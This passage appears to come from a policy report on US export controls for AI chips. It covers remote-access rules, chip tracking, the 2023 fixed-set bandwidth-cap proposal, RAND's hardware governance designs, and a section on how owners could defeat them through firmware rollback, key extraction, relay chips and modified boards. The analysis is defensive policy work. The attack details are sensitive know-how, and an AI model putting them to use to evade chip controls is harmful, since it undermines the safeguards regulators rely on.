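The rule requires exporters to obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide it, the agency presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use, unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Foreign data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that it is unclear what happens to those whose applications are still pending at the deadline.

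Another part of the rule could affect ordinary buyers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's ultimate parent company is American. The US government sees a high risk of diversion in these countries, and most licence exceptions are unavailable. How easily a shop in São Paulo can import an RTX 5090 will depend on whether the exceptions for gaming cards are still available.

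### Keeping track of chips after sale

A count of computing power is useful only if someone knows where the chips are, and NVIDIA has begun to collect some of this information itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that the company now requires its cloud partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to keep their official status. They must also provide at least 51% of their services to customers outside China. This quota fits the US government's view that an older rule already covers data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power.

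This arrangement gives NVIDIA influence over companies that value their partnership with it. It would not reveal a warehouse of gaming cards bought from shops or resellers.

Congress is considering a broader requirement in the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Bureau of Industry and Security to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. By October 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee had overwhelmingly approved the bill, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version. The Chip Security Act was not yet law.

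The bill's final text may or may not cover gaming cards. The version introduced in 2025 defined the chips by their export codes, including 3A090. If Congress keeps that definition, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 would need tracking when exported, but gaming cards with a total processing performance below 4,800 would not. A definition limited to data-centre chips would exclude all gaming cards.

Unlike a fixed-set restriction, tracking would not itself limit which cards can work together. It could reveal that 2,000 cards exported to Malaysia had ended up in one building in China, but the cards would keep working together until somebody acted on the information.

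### Counting computing power or limiting the links

Aggregate TPP does not measure how well chips are connected. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 2,271 RTX 4090s to a Chinese company, which runs a separate copy of a small AI model on each one. The cards hardly need to exchange data, but together they exceed the threshold. A fixed-set restriction would not interfere with this use, because each card would be working alone.

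If an American company uses the same cards in Texas to train one large model, the November rule does not apply, but a fixed-set restriction would slow the training as much as it would anywhere else. This is because a chip can check whether another chip is in its permitted set, but not whether the company using it has a Chinese parent.

The legal approach places no burden on most gamers, because a single RTX 4090 accounts for less than 0.05% of the threshold and they use their cards at home rather than in a data centre. A hardware limit would have to be present in every card, including the vast majority that are only ever used in gaming PCs, and any fault in it would affect their owners.

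A working fixed-set restriction would still apply to cards smuggled into China, and nobody would need to know who had them. The licence requirement, by contrast, depends on what the exporter knows, and the smuggling cases show how false documents can hide a destination. Someone who buys cards one at a time from shops may never deal with an exporter who could see the total.

A fixed-set limit would apply only to cards built with it. The RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s already sold have no such limit, and a workshop can keep them running for years. The November rule can apply to some of these older cards, because a foreign data centre that starts using covered chips for the restricted purpose needs permission even if it installed them long ago.

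## The US Commerce Department's 2023 proposal: 256 chips and a 1 GB/s cap

The October 2023 rule that removed the threshold for chip-to-chip bandwidth also asked the public to help design a far tighter limit on links between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security ended the rule with seven questions. In the second, it suggested that it could exempt AI chips from its controls if they worked at full speed in a small group but were no use for building a very large cluster.

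### What the agency asked for

The question's example of such a product would contain up to 256 AI accelerators (chips such as data-centre GPUs), along with central processors and the network cards that connect computers. These parts could communicate with one another at full speed, but the product could not exchange data with the outside faster than 1 GB a second "in at least one of the input or output direction". In one possible version, each device would prove its identity to the others with a cryptographic signature, using private keys held in its own tamperproof root of trust.

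The agency wanted to stop buyers from training "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", meaning general-purpose models that could also help with uses such as weapons or surveillance. Training at a small or medium scale would still be possible. The 256-chip limit was only an example, and the agency did not explain how it chose that number or the 1 GB/s cap.

In return, the product could be exempt from export codes 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers that contain them. At the time, the agency presumed it would refuse licences to send such items to China, so an exemption could have reopened a large market. The agency asked for specific designs that would be hard to circumvent, the time and cost of bringing them to market, and evidence of customer demand. It also invited suggestions for other hardware-based ways to limit the training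 of large models.

The question is about controlled chips in general and does not mention gaming cards. A product with hundreds of accelerators and its own network cards would fill several server racks. Gaming cards are more relevant to the fifth question, in which the agency asked how to define chips not meant for data centres.

The offer also gave makers of gaming cards little reason to take part. Cards with a TPP below 4,800 were already exempt, and switching off some of a chip's cores, as NVIDIA did for the RTX 4090 D, was much simpler than designing a new security system. An exemption would have been more valuable for the H100, whose TPP is more than three times the limit.

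### How the scheme would work

The question doesn't specify most of the engineering. Any version would have to define the set, recognise its members, and measure and slow the traffic entering or leaving it.

The manufacturer could define the set by writing a list of partners into each chip at the factory, or by issuing a signed list once it had assembled the product. Intel can already change what some chips do after their sale. Its On Demand service, cited in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), can remotely activate features in Xeon server processors. A list that the manufacturer could update would make repairs easier, because some of the 256 accelerators will eventually fail, and the others would treat a replacement that wasn't on their list as outside the set. As with an adjustable cap, though, a forged update could make the set bigger.

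A device could use attestation to recognise a partner by sending it a random number to sign. The number must be new each time so that an impostor cannot replay an old signature. This method depends on the private keys staying secret, and RAND later examined how attackers might extract them.

Each device would also have to count the data it exchanges with anything it does not recognise. This is easy for a single chip but harder for a product with hundreds of ports. The network cards are a natural place to count because they belong to the set, but an owner could replace them, so the accelerators would need counters too. A strict design could give each of the 256 accelerators an equal share of the total, or about 4 MB a second. A more flexible one would let the devices share the allowance and report their usage to one another.

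Slowing the traffic is the most familiar part, because ordinary network equipment already does it. A device keeps an allowance that grows by 1 GB every second, up to a ceiling. Sending data uses up the allowance, and when it runs out, the device holds back the remaining data until more allowance builds up. The Commerce Department did not specify the ceiling in its question. With a ceiling of 3,600 GB, a set could save up an hour's allowance and use it in one burst, but it could not sustain an average speed above 1 GB/s.

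Capping data transfer in only one direction could be enough because training needs both. To synchronise gradients, each set must send its own results and receive those of the others, and the usual method does both at once in equal amounts. If every set can send only 1 GB a second, none can receive data from the others any faster, even with unrestricted inputs. Capping only the inputs would have the same effect.

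Leaving one direction uncapped makes the product more useful to a legitimate owner. If the cap applied only to output, for example, the owner could load models and large video collections at full speed. Answers to users' questions would easily fit under the cap because text takes up very little space.

### A worked example

Suppose a company joins forty sets, or 10,240 chips, to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. Each set holds a full copy of the model and processes 250,000 tokens before it exchanges gradients with the others. The cluster therefore processes 10 million tokens per training step.

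Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 420 billion operations per token for this model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a set of 256 chips performs about 10¹⁷ and processes its 250,000 tokens in about one second. The assumed chip speed is about 40% of an H100's theoretical 16-bit speed, which is close to the efficiency that DeepSeek reported.

As in the earlier example, the gradient is 140 GB. With this many copies, each one sends about 280 GB, which takes about 280 seconds at 1 GB a second. The chips would be busy less than 0.4% of the time. Without the cap, a set with one 50 GB/s network card per chip could send the same data in about 0.02 seconds.

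Joining the forty sets would make training slower. One set working alone has no other sets to wait for and processes about 244,000 tokens a second, while the forty together would process about 36,000. The company would need around 270 sets, or 70,000 chips, to match the speed of one set.

Good engineers could reduce the delay by using ordinary servers with unrestricted links to collect the gradients, average them and send back the result. Each set would then send only 140 GB. Or they could spread each copy of the model over four sets, with 20 of its 80 layers in each. Each set would then exchange only a quarter of the gradient, though it would also have to pass intermediate results to its neighbours. This would cut the total to about 96 GB per set per step and raise the cluster's speed to about 100,000 tokens a second, still less than half the speed of one set.

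Training methods that exchange far less data would be a bigger threat to the scheme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. That reduction would cut the exchange in this example to an average of 2.8 seconds per step, and the forty sets would train almost eleven times as fast as one set.

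The example also assumes that the cap applies to the whole set, as the agency's wording suggests. If each of the 256 chips could send 1 GB a second, the set could send 256 GB a second and finish the exchange in about 1.1 seconds. The calculation takes about as long, so the chips could avoid most of the delay by calculating and communicating at the same time, as DeepSeek's did. A cap on each chip would therefore do very little to slow this kind of training.

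### Larger models and different sets

The table keeps the same cap, chip speed and 250,000 tokens per set, and changes the size of the model or the set.

| Parameters | Chips in the set | Calculation | Exchange | Exchange time ÷ calculation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 256 | 0.1 seconds | 28 seconds | 273 |
| 70 billion | 256 | 1.0 second | 280 seconds | 273 |
| 700 billion | 256 | 10 seconds | 2,800 seconds | 273 |
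| 70 billion | 64 | 4.1 seconds | 280 seconds | 68 |
| 70 billion | 1,024 | 0.26 seconds | 280 seconds | 1,092 |

A model's gradient and the calculation it needs for each token grow at the same rate as the model gets larger, so the model's size does not affect the proportion of time that the chips spend waiting. A larger set of chips does increase that proportion, because it finishes its calculation sooner and then waits just as long.

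The number of tokens between exchanges matters much more. A set of 256 chips would have to process about 68 million tokens between exchanges to spend half its time calculating. Forty such sets would use 2.7 billion tokens in each training step, about 270 times as many as in the example. Steps that large waste much of the computation, because beyond a certain point more tokens barely improve the estimate of how the parameters should change.

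The cap would slow training more for mixture-of-experts models, which have to synchronise all their parameters but use only a small share of them for each token. If a company trained DeepSeek-V3 this way, each set would need about 0.6 seconds to process 250,000 tokens and 45 minutes to exchange the gradients.

A cap on outside traffic does not limit what a set can do by itself. At the assumed speed, 256 H100s could perform as many operations as DeepSeek-V3's training in about 14 months, though they would need 31 years to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the revoked US reporting rule. At the same efficiency, 256 B300s would match DeepSeek-V3's training in six months and reach the threshold in nearly 14 years. A limit on the number of chips therefore allows more computation with each new chip generation. The combined TPP of 256 H100s is about a third of the 12 million threshold in the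 November 2026 rule on remote access, but 256 B300s exceed it.

Even a much smaller set could be enough for some of the uses that worry the US government. *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that training a leading general-purpose model at a reasonable cost takes thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, but that a leading specialised model needs only tens to hundreds. Specialised models do tasks such as writing code, predicting protein sequences and guiding robots. A company could train many of them within a single set of 256 chips, and the cap would hardly affect it.

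### What the public comments said

The Bureau of Industry and Security originally asked for comments by 18 December 2023 but extended the deadline to January 2024. By mid-February, it had received 41 comments on the rule as a whole. The US chip industry's trade association and a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk both answered the second question and disagreed on almost every point.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, gave the question a single paragraph in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024). It warned that American suppliers would face costs well beyond designing and building the mechanism, because foreign customers might avoid chips they thought the US government could use to monitor them. It also thought it "highly unlikely" that such mechanisms could track semiconductors, since the industry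 ships more than a trillion a year.

The objection about tracking doesn't apply to the agency's example, because a chip could check its partners and slow its traffic without reporting to anyone. The limit also wouldn't have to be in all trillion chips, most of which have nothing to do with AI. The worry about customers' trust is more serious. A buyer in another country can't easily inspect a sealed security circuit and may not believe that it only limits bandwidth. The association also said in its letter that even foreign customers not directly affected by US rules were already choosing other suppliers to avoid future trouble. It gave no sales figures for chips with built-in restrictions, which did not yet exist.

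For products sold in shops, the association preferred a legal exemption with no technical limit. It asked the agency to exclude chips that are "not susceptible of effective control because of the way they are sold", and suggested modeling this on an existing exemption for software that anyone can buy from a retailer and install without much help. Gaming cards fit that description well, so the exclusion could have freed the RTX 4090 from export controls without making it harder to use in a cluster.

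Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *FLI Response to BIS*, supported the agency's idea on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. They argued that smuggling would undermine ordinary export controls more than it would undermine limits built into the hardware. They also argued that such limits would restrict dangerous uses instead of whole countries, so American companies could keep selling to harmless customers in China. They thought the mechanisms could work without giving anyone a hidden way to spy on users, though the chip industry feared buyers would believe otherwise.

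They also expected that chipmakers could modify their current products without serious costs. They reasoned that all the relevant AI chips had some form of trusted platform module, a component that stores encryption keys, and that the H100 could also isolate parts of its memory from outside access.

That is probably too optimistic for a fixed-set restriction. Stored keys would help a chip recognise its partners, but the chip would also need to measure and slow its outside traffic without letting the owner switch this off. Chaudhry and Klein did not explain how existing chips would do this. Their working demonstration, built with the company Mithril Security, instead let the owner of an AI model lend it to someone else without revealing its parameters, measure the borrower's use, and shut the model down if necessary. It ran on Intel central processors, and they acknowledged that it was too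 slow for practical use and did not yet address some attacks on the hardware.

Chaudhry and Klein listed a different form of the agency's idea among their future projects. A chip that detected it was in a cluster above a certain size or connection speed would request remote approval to continue. Like the adjustable cap that O'Gara and colleagues describe, this would allow exceptions for trusted customers, but it would also add to the industry's concern about surveillance. They recommended a pilot programme and asked the agency to help chipmakers and other experts test the security of existing hardware.

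Neither response gave a development cost, a delivery date or an estimate of how many customers would buy the restricted product. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* later suggested that limits built into chips in general would probably take several years of research and need manufacturers' cooperation, but it did not estimate the cost or schedule of any particular design.

Several other organisations left the second question alone:

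- The Software & Information Industry Association's *SIIA Response to BIS RFC on Export Controls* (2024) concentrated on cloud computing and legal definitions. It argued that cloud companies usually can't see what their customers are training, so rules that depend on them knowing would fail. A fixed-set limit would not depend on that knowledge.
- CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* also dealt with cloud access, which was the subject of the agency's first question.
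- The CNAS experts answered the fifth question instead. They thought that the problem of separating data-centre chips from consumer chips was "to some extent intractable", and that developers could train specialised models fairly cheaply on gaming cards.
- The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* asked for an exception so that companies could repair consumer products with controlled chips, such as game consoles. Chinese law requires sellers to provide replacement parts for up to two years after a sale.

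The Business Council's request points to a practical problem with a fixed set. If a product's chips recognise only one another, the manufacturer can't just post a new part to the customer. Someone has to add the new part to the set and remove the broken one, and the manufacturer would want to be sure that the old part was out of use. The council suggested that customers could return faulty components for destruction, which would also help the manufacturer confirm this.

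No chipmaker's answer to the second question has turned up outside the official docket, though the docket's 41 comments may include one. This gap matters because companies such as NVIDIA are in the best position to say what the change would cost and whether their customers would accept it.

### What the agency did next

No known later rule or announcement adopts the idea, tests it or explains why the agency decided against it. In April 2024, the agency issued a rule that revised and clarified the October 2023 controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*. The Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls again and added controls on the parameters of some advanced AI models. The government has since rescinded that rule.

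The case-by-case review that the agency introduced in January 2026 for some chip exports to China does not require a limit on clusters either. To qualify, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second, as NVIDIA's H200 does. Neither threshold concerns the links between chips, so a manufacturer can qualify for the easier review with a chip that connects to others at full speed. This removes much of the commercial reason to develop a fixed set.

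The problem behind the 2023 question remains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that US export controls depend on preventing buyers from combining lower-performance chips, but provide no way to do so. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this only for some foreign data centres.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* considers requiring data centres to use slow cables or keep groups of chips physically apart, which would be quicker than introducing new chips. It attributes the cable idea to the 2023 rule, but the agency's second question describes a limit built into the product and does not mention cables. Slow cables would need no new hardware, but inspectors would have to check that nobody replaced them with faster ones. Such checks might be feasible in a few hundred large data centres, but not in millions of homes with gaming PCs.

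## RAND's "Fixed Set" design and the attacks it must withstand

The Commerce Department had asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent. RAND published one in January 2024, the month the comment period ended, in an 81-page working paper called *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions for exempting chips from export codes 3A090 and 4A090, as the department had offered to do. According to RAND's summary, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Gabriel Kulp and six co-authors considered which policy goals such mechanisms could serve, who might attack them and how to protect them.

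### What RAND proposed

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, describes the Fixed Set as a "pod" of preauthorised chips that exchange data at high speed but have restricted links to anything else. This is close to the department's own example, which has a 1 GB/s cap. In a later report that Kulp co-wrote with O'Gara and colleagues, each chip is authorised in advance as part of an assembled pod.

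RAND's other design, offline licensing, limits how much a chip can compute instead of which chips it can work with. The owner would need a signed digital licence to keep the chip at full speed. When the licence ran out, the chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

The paper's subtitle suggests that it covers chips under the two export codes, which have included the RTX 4090 since October 2023. But the Fixed Set builds on security features of the H100, a data-centre chip, that gaming cards may lack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the company's main security system works on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. The RTX 5090 is also a Blackwell chip, but the products listed in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, such as the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, are for servers.

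### What the H100 already had

The H100 has a root of trust and supports attestation with a secret key that NVIDIA writes into each chip during manufacture. It also has counters that record arithmetic operations, memory use, power, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. According to Ansari, RAND suggested that a manufacturer could adapt these counters for governance by adding circuits that set maximum values.

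The H100 lacks the restriction itself, which would slow its traffic with any device not on a list.

The counters would need work too. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for enforcement because NVIDIA built them for debugging and firmware can reach them. They also conflict with confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data secret from whoever runs the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the full version of confidential computing disables the counters because they could reveal what the chip is doing. A fixed set would probably need separate traffic meters that only the chip's own security processor can read.

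NVIDIA has made more progress on recognising groups of chips. It says attestation on H100 and H200 servers can now cover eight GPUs and the four switches that join them, although NVLink traffic stays unencrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

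So a manufacturer could now build the full-speed half of a fixed set largely from existing parts. But operators can choose whether to turn on confidential computing, and a fixed set would have to stay on even if the owner wanted it off.

### Why an owner is harder to stop than an intruder

The owner of a chip can attack it more freely than a remote intruder, who has to get in through a network, avoid notice and finish before the victim fixes the flaw. The owner can disconnect the chip from the internet, refuse updates, measure its power use for months, cut it open, and buy another if it breaks.

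According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA designed confidential computing to withstand software attacks and basic physical attacks, such as tapping the PCIe connection, but not "sophisticated physical attacks", which include opening the chip's package to probe the wiring inside. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that probing a chip this way is difficult and likely to destroy it.

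Someone building a large cluster can afford to destroy a few chips. At the November 2026 price, 10,000 RTX 5090s would cost about $66 million, and destroying a hundred to find a weakness would add only 1%. O'Gara and colleagues also note that the equipment is getting cheaper, including electron microscopes for imaging a chip and focused ion beams for altering it.

The difficulty of an attack then depends on whether the attacker has to repeat the work for each chip, a point the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) made in a critique of the RAND paper and a similar proposal from CNAS. If every chip has the same software flaw, one discovery unlocks them all. If the attacker must extract a different key from each chip with special equipment, the effort grows with the size of the cluster. Rohlf thought a worthwhile design would at least have to force attackers to attack each chip separately.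 If extraction took one laboratory a day per card, ten laboratories would need almost three years to unlock 10,000 cards, by which time faster chips would be on sale.

Rohlf also doubted that manufacturers could repair a flaw after sale, because the people exploiting it would have the chips. He accepted that the security chip in Apple's iPhone had held up well in recent years, but expected governments to spend far more on breaking an export control than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

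### Altered firmware

The most direct attack is to replace the firmware that applies the cap. Secure boot defends against this by letting the chip run only firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer.

Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, pieced together how this works on the H100. A small security processor starts first, running code built permanently into the chip. It then checks the firmware of the processor that controls the rest of the GPU. The chip also combines its secret key with measurements of its firmware to produce the key that signs its attestation reports. Each report has space for 64 measurements, and whoever receives it compares them with a list of approved values from NVIDIA.

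A valid signature does not prove that firmware is safe, because an old version with a known flaw still has one. NVIDIA's system is meant to resist rollback to such a version. But all the chips in a fixed set belong to the same owner, who could choose never to update any of them.

Gu and colleagues tested the protections on an H100 and found weaknesses, which they reported to NVIDIA. Some of the data controlling commands to the GPU was unencrypted, so someone controlling the server might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They also tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers. The protection hid almost all of them, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do. The researchers did not demonstrate loading altered firmware, but their findings show how hard it is for outsiders to judge a system whose most important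 parts are secret.

The central processor is a more serious weak point. NVIDIA's attestation check runs in a protected area of an Intel or AMD processor, and if an attacker breaks into that area, the GPU's protections fail too. Gu and colleagues cite several flaws that researchers found in AMD's protected area in 2025, and others in Intel's in 2025 and 2026. The owner of a fixed set also controls the central processor, so the GPUs should check one another directly.

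### Stolen keys and cloned identities

If attackers extract a chip's secret key, they can copy it to another device and pass that device off as the original. This would be particularly damaging to a fixed set, because its list contains identities, not physical chips. A genuine chip would fully open its links to any number of copies of a permitted partner, unless the chips in the set shared information about which devices they were connected to.

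On the H100, only one security processor can read the identity key. Tee and Happel (2026) argue in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with the chip in a laboratory could still extract the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. The studies they cite demonstrate these techniques on other kinds of chip.

NVIDIA runs an online service for checking whether it has withdrawn a chip's certificate, so it could cancel an identity that turned up in two places. But this works only if somebody notices the copy and the chips go online to check, and a cluster in a sealed warehouse need never contact NVIDIA.

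Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by its physical quirks instead. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to read and increase a shared counter. Tiny manufacturing differences affect which part reaches the counter first, and the order over many rounds serves as a fingerprint. A random number, called a seed, determines which parts race and how long each one waits. The verifier sends a new seed every time, as in attestation.

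They tested 24 rented H200s, running the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds. They used eight of every ten runs as a reference and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run, which took about 2.9 seconds, identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%.

The result is promising, but the test was small. With an error rate of 1.2%, a single check of a 256-chip set would misidentify about three chips, and each would lose its fast links until a second check corrected the mistake. Tee and Happel did not establish whether fingerprints stay stable as a chip ages or changes temperature, or whether an attacker could simulate them. They were considering location checks, in which a trusted server keeps the reference fingerprints, but a fixed set that worked offline would have to store them inside the chips. A fingerprint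 also contains no information about the firmware a chip is running, so it could strengthen attestation but not replace it.

### Relaying data through a permitted chip

O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker could compromise just a few devices and use them to pass averaged gradients between sets that are supposed to be separate. The other chips would communicate only with their permitted partners and behave normally.

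In the earlier example of forty sets with 256 chips each, a set needs one second to process its text and then 280 seconds to exchange gradients through the cap. If the attacker breaks the cap on one chip in each set, and that chip has a 50 GB/s network card, the exchange takes about 5.6 seconds. The forty sets would then train about six times as fast as one set alone. Breaking the cap on eight chips in each set would make them almost 24 times as fast, even with 97% of the chips still capped. These figures leave out the time to gather the gradient inside each set.

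Small sets are much better protected against this. If a set contains eight chips, the attacker has to break at least one chip in eight, and if every card is its own set, he has to break every card. This favours a restriction on gaming cards, since most gaming computers have only one card.

If the cap applied only to NVLink, the owner could also bypass it by sending data over PCIe to the central processor and on to other GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues expect training this way to be slower than normal, and suggest adding delay to PCIe connections to discourage it. On a gaming card, the cap would have to apply to PCIe in any case.

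A relay can also defeat the identity check by having a genuine chip answer a challenge for a device outside the set. Encrypting the links would prevent this if the keys came from the identity check. An H100 in its protected mode already does something similar with the server's driver, agreeing on a shared secret when the chip starts up and deriving all their encryption keys from it. Link encryption would not stop a compromised member of the set, because it has a valid key.

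### Insiders and modified boards

Anyone at the manufacturer who can sign firmware, issue identities or change the design could undo the restriction on millions of chips at once, whether bribed, coerced or by mistake. NVIDIA once mistakenly released a driver that switched off its own limit on cryptocurrency mining. Rohlf thought it safe to assume that governments would try to steal the source code and get into the engineers' computers.

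One defence is to divide the authority. Ansari describes proposals in which a licence needs approval from most or all of a group of governments, and a manufacturer could apply the same rule to firmware or to changes in a set's membership. Another is to publish the design of the security processor. Outsiders can inspect existing open designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for deliberate weaknesses, but they cannot easily confirm that the finished chip matches the published design. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden alterations harder to find.

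The attack with the clearest precedent is moving the GPU to a modified circuit board, which Chinese workshops already do with gaming GPUs. The H100 has some protection against this because it does its own firmware check, which still applies on a new board, although on some boards a separate security chip also helps with checking. However, a setting that turns on the protected mode can be stored in a memory chip outside the GPU. If a manufacturer stored the list of partners there, the GPU would have to verify the list's signature every time it started.

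O'Gara and colleagues also suggest pairing components, so that a GPU works only with the memory and other parts it left the factory with. That would stop many of the conversions, but it would also prevent an honest repair shop from replacing a faulty memory chip without the manufacturer's help.

### Spreading enforcement across the chip

If a single circuit applies the cap, an attacker can remove the cap by finding and disabling that circuit. James Petrie, one of O'Gara's co-authors, has designed embedded off-switches that avoid this weakness. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. Each block has an allowance that falls as the chip works, and it stops its piece of circuitry when the allowance reaches zero. Only a signed licence can top up the allowance. To bypass the off-switches, an attacker would have to disable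 most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Ansari puts each block at about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. However, the blocks are exposed all over the chip, with no single barrier around them.

Petrie designed the off-switches for licensing, but a manufacturer could put similar blocks in the circuits that send data off the chip, so that the fast links open only for a verified partner. This would also meet an objection in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), which calls a complete shutdown too drastic because it disrupts everything else on the system. A gaming card with blocks only in its links could keep drawing pictures if the check failed, though it would receive new data slowly.

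The main alternative, FlexHEG, puts enforcement in one "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which makes it a natural place for a bandwidth cap. Ansari considers the processor easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but it is also a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

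### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof designs

A tamper-evident design leaves marks that an inspector can quickly find, but it does not stop an attack. A tamper-proof design makes the attack impossible for any relevant attacker, whatever their budget. O'Gara and colleagues place tamper-resistant designs between the two because these designs stop some attackers but not the richest.

CNAS (2024) recommended starting with tamper evidence, which it considered relatively feasible and possibly sufficient where inspectors can check the chips periodically. Later generations could add full tamper-proofing and reduce the need for inspections. Ansari also favours tamper evidence for international agreements and compares it to nuclear inspections, which aim to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible.

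Like checks on slow cables, such inspections are impractical in homes. An inspector who could check ten homes a day, 250 days a year, would reach 2,500 cards if each home had one, so checking a million cards once a year would take 400 inspectors. They would also need a legal right to enter people's homes. Home inspections would miss anyone who had altered thousands of cards for a cluster, because those cards would be kept in a warehouse, which inspectors would have to know about first. Repair centres could look for marks on cards that came in under warranty, but nobody with an altered card has to send it in.

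A restriction on gaming cards would therefore have to resist tampering without help from inspectors. O'Gara and colleagues describe some of the possibilities:

- A fine electrical mesh around the chip could detect an attempt to open it.
- Radio waves inside the enclosure could detect changes in its shape.
- The chip could derive its secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure, so that breaking the enclosure would destroy the key even with the power off.

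The hardware could respond to an intrusion by erasing the keys, blowing fuses or destroying the chip. One way to destroy the chip is to coat it with nanothermite, a reactive layer that burns when a charge ignites it.

A company seems unlikely to sell that to teenagers. Even the milder measures have to let heat escape from a card that draws up to 575 watts, and survive being knocked, cleaned and moved between computers. If false alarms disabled one card in 10,000 each year, 100 of every million owners would lose a working card.

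O'Gara and colleagues suggest exempting gaming GPUs from monitoring to protect privacy and keep the rules focused on the riskiest hardware. The privacy argument is weaker for a fixed set, which need not report on anyone. An exemption would also not address bulk purchases of gaming cards for AI training.

### How close the design is to production

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are. He rates networking limits built into chips "speculative", the lowest of four ratings, for concepts without a clear path to implementation. External limits on cluster size are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research.

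He gives the low rating because no chip with such a limit exists, training methods that need less communication are improving quickly, and nobody has worked out which bandwidth would prevent the largest training runs without harming legitimate scientific computing. External limits, such as slow cables, can use ordinary equipment, but they depend on the integrity of the site and continued oversight, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Homes have neither, so external limits, though more practical, are of little use for gaming cards.

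The rating may be slightly harsh on the engineering. Ansari places embedded off-switches one step higher, at "requires R&D", although they have no working prototype either and would need many of the same parts. Improvements in training are a reason to doubt that a fixed set would be useful, but they don't make it harder to build. The missing bandwidth analysis, however, is a gap in the design, because a manufacturer can't build a cap without choosing a number.

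Experts in hardware security, machine learning and policy discussed the same problems at a workshop in August 2024, which led to the report by O'Gara and colleagues. Kulp took part and was a lead author of the report, but was not speaking for RAND. O'Gara and colleagues left open how large the set and the cap should be, how to verify a set remotely, and how to replace a broken chip securely. They were also unsure which equipment should enforce the limit. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the owner might easily tamper with that software. Chips, network cards and switches are harder to alter, but each can monitor little beyond its own connections.

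Estimates of the development time depend on how much of the chip has to change:

- O'Gara and colleagues say that major changes to the design of an AI chip could take several years to reach production.
- A more specific estimate, which Ansari cites for counting computation on the chip, is 18 months to four years of development by leading chip companies, and then four more years for the new chips to become widespread.
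- Offline licensing could be quicker. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) suggests that existing chips with certain common security features could support it within a year, through a firmware update.

If a fixed set took as long as the second estimate and work began in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. A firmware version might arrive sooner, but it would be easier to bypass. It could also only slow links that the firmware already controls.

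The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of US policy proposals, lists selling AI chips in fixed sets as one possible condition for exporting them. Such a condition would not cover chips already sold, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts a similar gap in coverage during a move to FlexHEG. O'Gara and colleagues hope that regular replacement will limit the damage from successful attacks, since AI chips in data centres last about three years and each new generation can fix flaws in the previous one. Gaming cards are not replaced on a regular schedule, and an attacker who had defeated the protections on one model could keep buying it second-hand.

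## The design applied to a home gaming PC

RAND and the Commerce Department had in mind a product that one company assembles. The parts of a gaming PC usually come from several companies, and the owner may change them over the years. The test machine in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 PCI-Express Scaling* is typical, combining an NVIDIA graphics chip with an AMD processor, an MSI motherboard, Thermaltake memory and Microsoft's Windows. None of these companies could have written a list of permitted partners at the factory, because none knew which parts the others would supply.

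### What the set would be

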